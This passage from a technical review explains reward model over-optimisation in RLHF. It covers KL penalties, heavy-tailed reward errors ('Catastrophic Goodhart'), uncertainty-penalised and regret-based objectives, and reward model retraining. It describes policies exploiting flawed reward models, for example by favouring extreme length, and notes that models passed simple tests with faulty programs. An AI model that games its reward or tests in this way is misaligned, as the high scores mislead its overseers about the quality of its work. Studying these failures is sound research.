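Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect was therefore similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

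In this design, the gold model defined what was good, so the results could not reflect flaws in human judgement. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may have been more alike than a reward model and a person are.

### Later measurements

DPO also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for the logarithm. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

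Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal values with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The gain stops growing once K passes the logarithm, so the recommended budget is about ln(pM). With p = 0.01, the limit is 6.4 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats.

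This is useful as a rough guide, but developers have no obvious way to measure p. The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse, because its lower bound assumes a proxy whose score equals the expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average. The experimenters chose the best distance, up to about 8 nats, after seeing the results, so the experiments did not test whether developers who followed the rule would stop in the right place.

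### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee for the KL penalty requires E_ref[exp(X/τ)] to be finite. It is infinite when the error X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of X exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can then fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

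The construction takes the responses whose measured reward exceeds a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for a constant c. This raises the average measured reward by at least about c, and the resulting KL divergence depends on how rare those responses were. The table compares a reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and one that exceeds x with probability exp(−x), using c = 10.

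| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

The average measured reward rises by about 15 in every row for the heavy tail and by about 10 for the exponential one. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this gain falls towards zero as the threshold rises. If the new probability shrinks a little more slowly than 1/t, the gain grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

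If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't change its average by much. For a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.2. Almost all of the measured gain is therefore error. Kwa and colleagues prove that language-model policies with this behaviour exist, since a language model's reward depends only on the finished text.

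Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are also independent of the true reward V. KL-penalised training multiplies each response's probability by exp((V + X)/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) × exp(X/τ). The second factor is independent of V, so it doesn't affect the distribution of V after training, provided that both factors have finite averages. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and τ = 0.5, training raises the mean of each by 2. The learned reward rises by 4, half of it from error, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 4 nats instead of 2 without the error. But the average true reward is as high as with a perfect reward model, and it keeps rising as τ falls.

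This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every value of V, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, and as selection becomes stricter, the average true reward levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same.

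They then tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random sequences. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that would produce the failure at a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

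These results make the catastrophic case look unlikely for those two models, but a sample of 16,000 gives little information about rarer responses. Picking the best of 16,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.7 nats, and training can exceed that. The tests also measured the total reward, and the researchers inferred from it that the errors were probably light-tailed too.

Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, which is the larger problem for the theory. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality, for example when extreme length raises an answer's learned reward but makes the answer worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. Aouad and colleagues' formula, which assumes normal rewards, fitted their data well, which is weak evidence for light tails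 over the range they tested. Dependent errors therefore seem a more pressing concern than heavy tails for the systems studied so far.

Heavy tails could still become a problem with other sources of reward. Developers could prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

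### Subtracting for uncertainty

A KL penalty treats every departure from the reference policy alike, whether or not the reward model has good evidence about the response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead penalise uncertainty about each response. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution p(r), and let an opponent substitute a worse distribution Q at a cost of τ KL(Q‖p). The opponent's best choice is p with each reward weighted by exp(−r/τ), which leaves an effective reward of

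−τ ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

This value never exceeds the average reward. It approaches the average as τ grows and the worst possible reward as τ approaches zero. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the value equals μ − s²/(2τ). The table shows a response whose reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

| τ | Effective reward | Normal formula | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
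| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −1.50 | 1.86 |

Suppose the reference policy gives this response the same probability as one whose reward is known to be 1. Standard training leaves them equally likely, because their average rewards are equal. With the effective reward, the response with the known reward gets 61% of the probability at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.2.

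Existing methods train several reward models and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the first two are limits of their formula, and that the third is what the formula gives when the scores are normally distributed. This third score can be far too pessimistic when the parameter τ is small. At τ = 0.2, it is −1.50 for a response that can't be worth less than 0.

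The last column of the table comes from treating training as Bayesian inference, with exp(r/τ) as the likelihood. Averaging that likelihood over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of τ ln E[exp(r/τ)], which favours responses whose reward is uncertain. An ordinary expected-reward calculation uses the mean and ignores the uncertainty, so neither approach penalises it. The reason to subtract a penalty for uncertainty is that optimisation selects overrated responses, which are probably more common where the reward model is unsure.

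This works only if the uncertainty estimate is realistic. If every reward model in a group was trained on feedback from annotators who overrate long answers, the models will give long answers similar scores and the formula will subtract almost nothing. Estimates from small groups are also poor. With five models, the typical error in the variance is about 71%. A heavy lower tail makes the effective reward minus infinity, and Hahami and colleagues suggest penalties based on quantiles in that case.

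Hahami and colleagues use the same τ to weight the penalty on the policy's distance from the reference and the penalty on the opponent. Lowering τ to let the policy move further therefore also makes it more pessimistic. They chose a single τ for simplicity and note that the two penalties can have different weights.

### Whether to restrain the policy or repair the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping a policy near its reference only restricts optimisation of the same flawed reward and can also block real improvements. Tang and colleagues' algebra supports the first point. Subtracting the KL-penalised objective under the true reward from the same objective under the learned reward cancels the penalty and leaves only the reward model's average error. The penalty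 therefore affects which responses the policy gives but doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that Tang and colleagues' error factor is small. Giving a 1% chance to a response that the reference policy produces once in a trillion samples adds only 0.22 nats to the KL divergence, but the factor is 10,000. Developers estimate the penalty from sampled responses and often clip extreme values to keep training stable. With a clipping threshold of 5, a response that has become e¹⁰ times as likely gets the same penalty as one that has become e⁵ times as likely, so clipping weakens the penalty on the responses whose probabilities have changed most.

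Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise worst-case regret. An opponent may change the rewards for a prompt by a total of δ, and regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available after the change. The table shows the result for options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 with δ = 1.

| Objective | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0.5 | Option worth 0 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
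| Worst-case reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |

An opponent trying to lower the reward subtracts 1 from the option the policy is most likely to choose, so the cautious policy chooses both options equally often, even though the evidence favours the first. The regret-based policy also spreads its choices but still favours the first option. In the researchers' benchmark, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods, and 0.79 for optimising the worst-case reward.

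These peaks show what each method can achieve if training stops at the right moment, which is hard to identify without a gold reward. The method has no explicit KL penalty, but it uses the KL divergence to help set δ. As δ grows, the optimal policy gets closer to giving every possible response equal probability, and a language model that did this would produce mostly gibberish. This objective lacks the information that a reference policy supplies about which responses are sensible.

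Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times over the same total distance would add b d ln k to the final gold score, assuming the constants stayed the same. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reward model's own scores to label the policy's latest responses. It labels those that score above the expected score for the prompt as good and the rest as bad, then trains the reward model on the clearer cases. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. This method may make the reward model more consistent on new responses, but it can't reveal the model's confident errors, because the labels come from the same scores.

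Some developers have dropped the KL penalty where a program can check the answers. In 2025, Yu and colleagues removed it from DAPO, a method for training language models to solve mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages a policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model, and it stabilises training. An accurate checker removes the first reason, and a model may need to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. But many checkers cover only part of what people want. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, passed simple tests with faulty programs. A checkable reward can therefore still need a limit on how strongly a policy is optimised against it.
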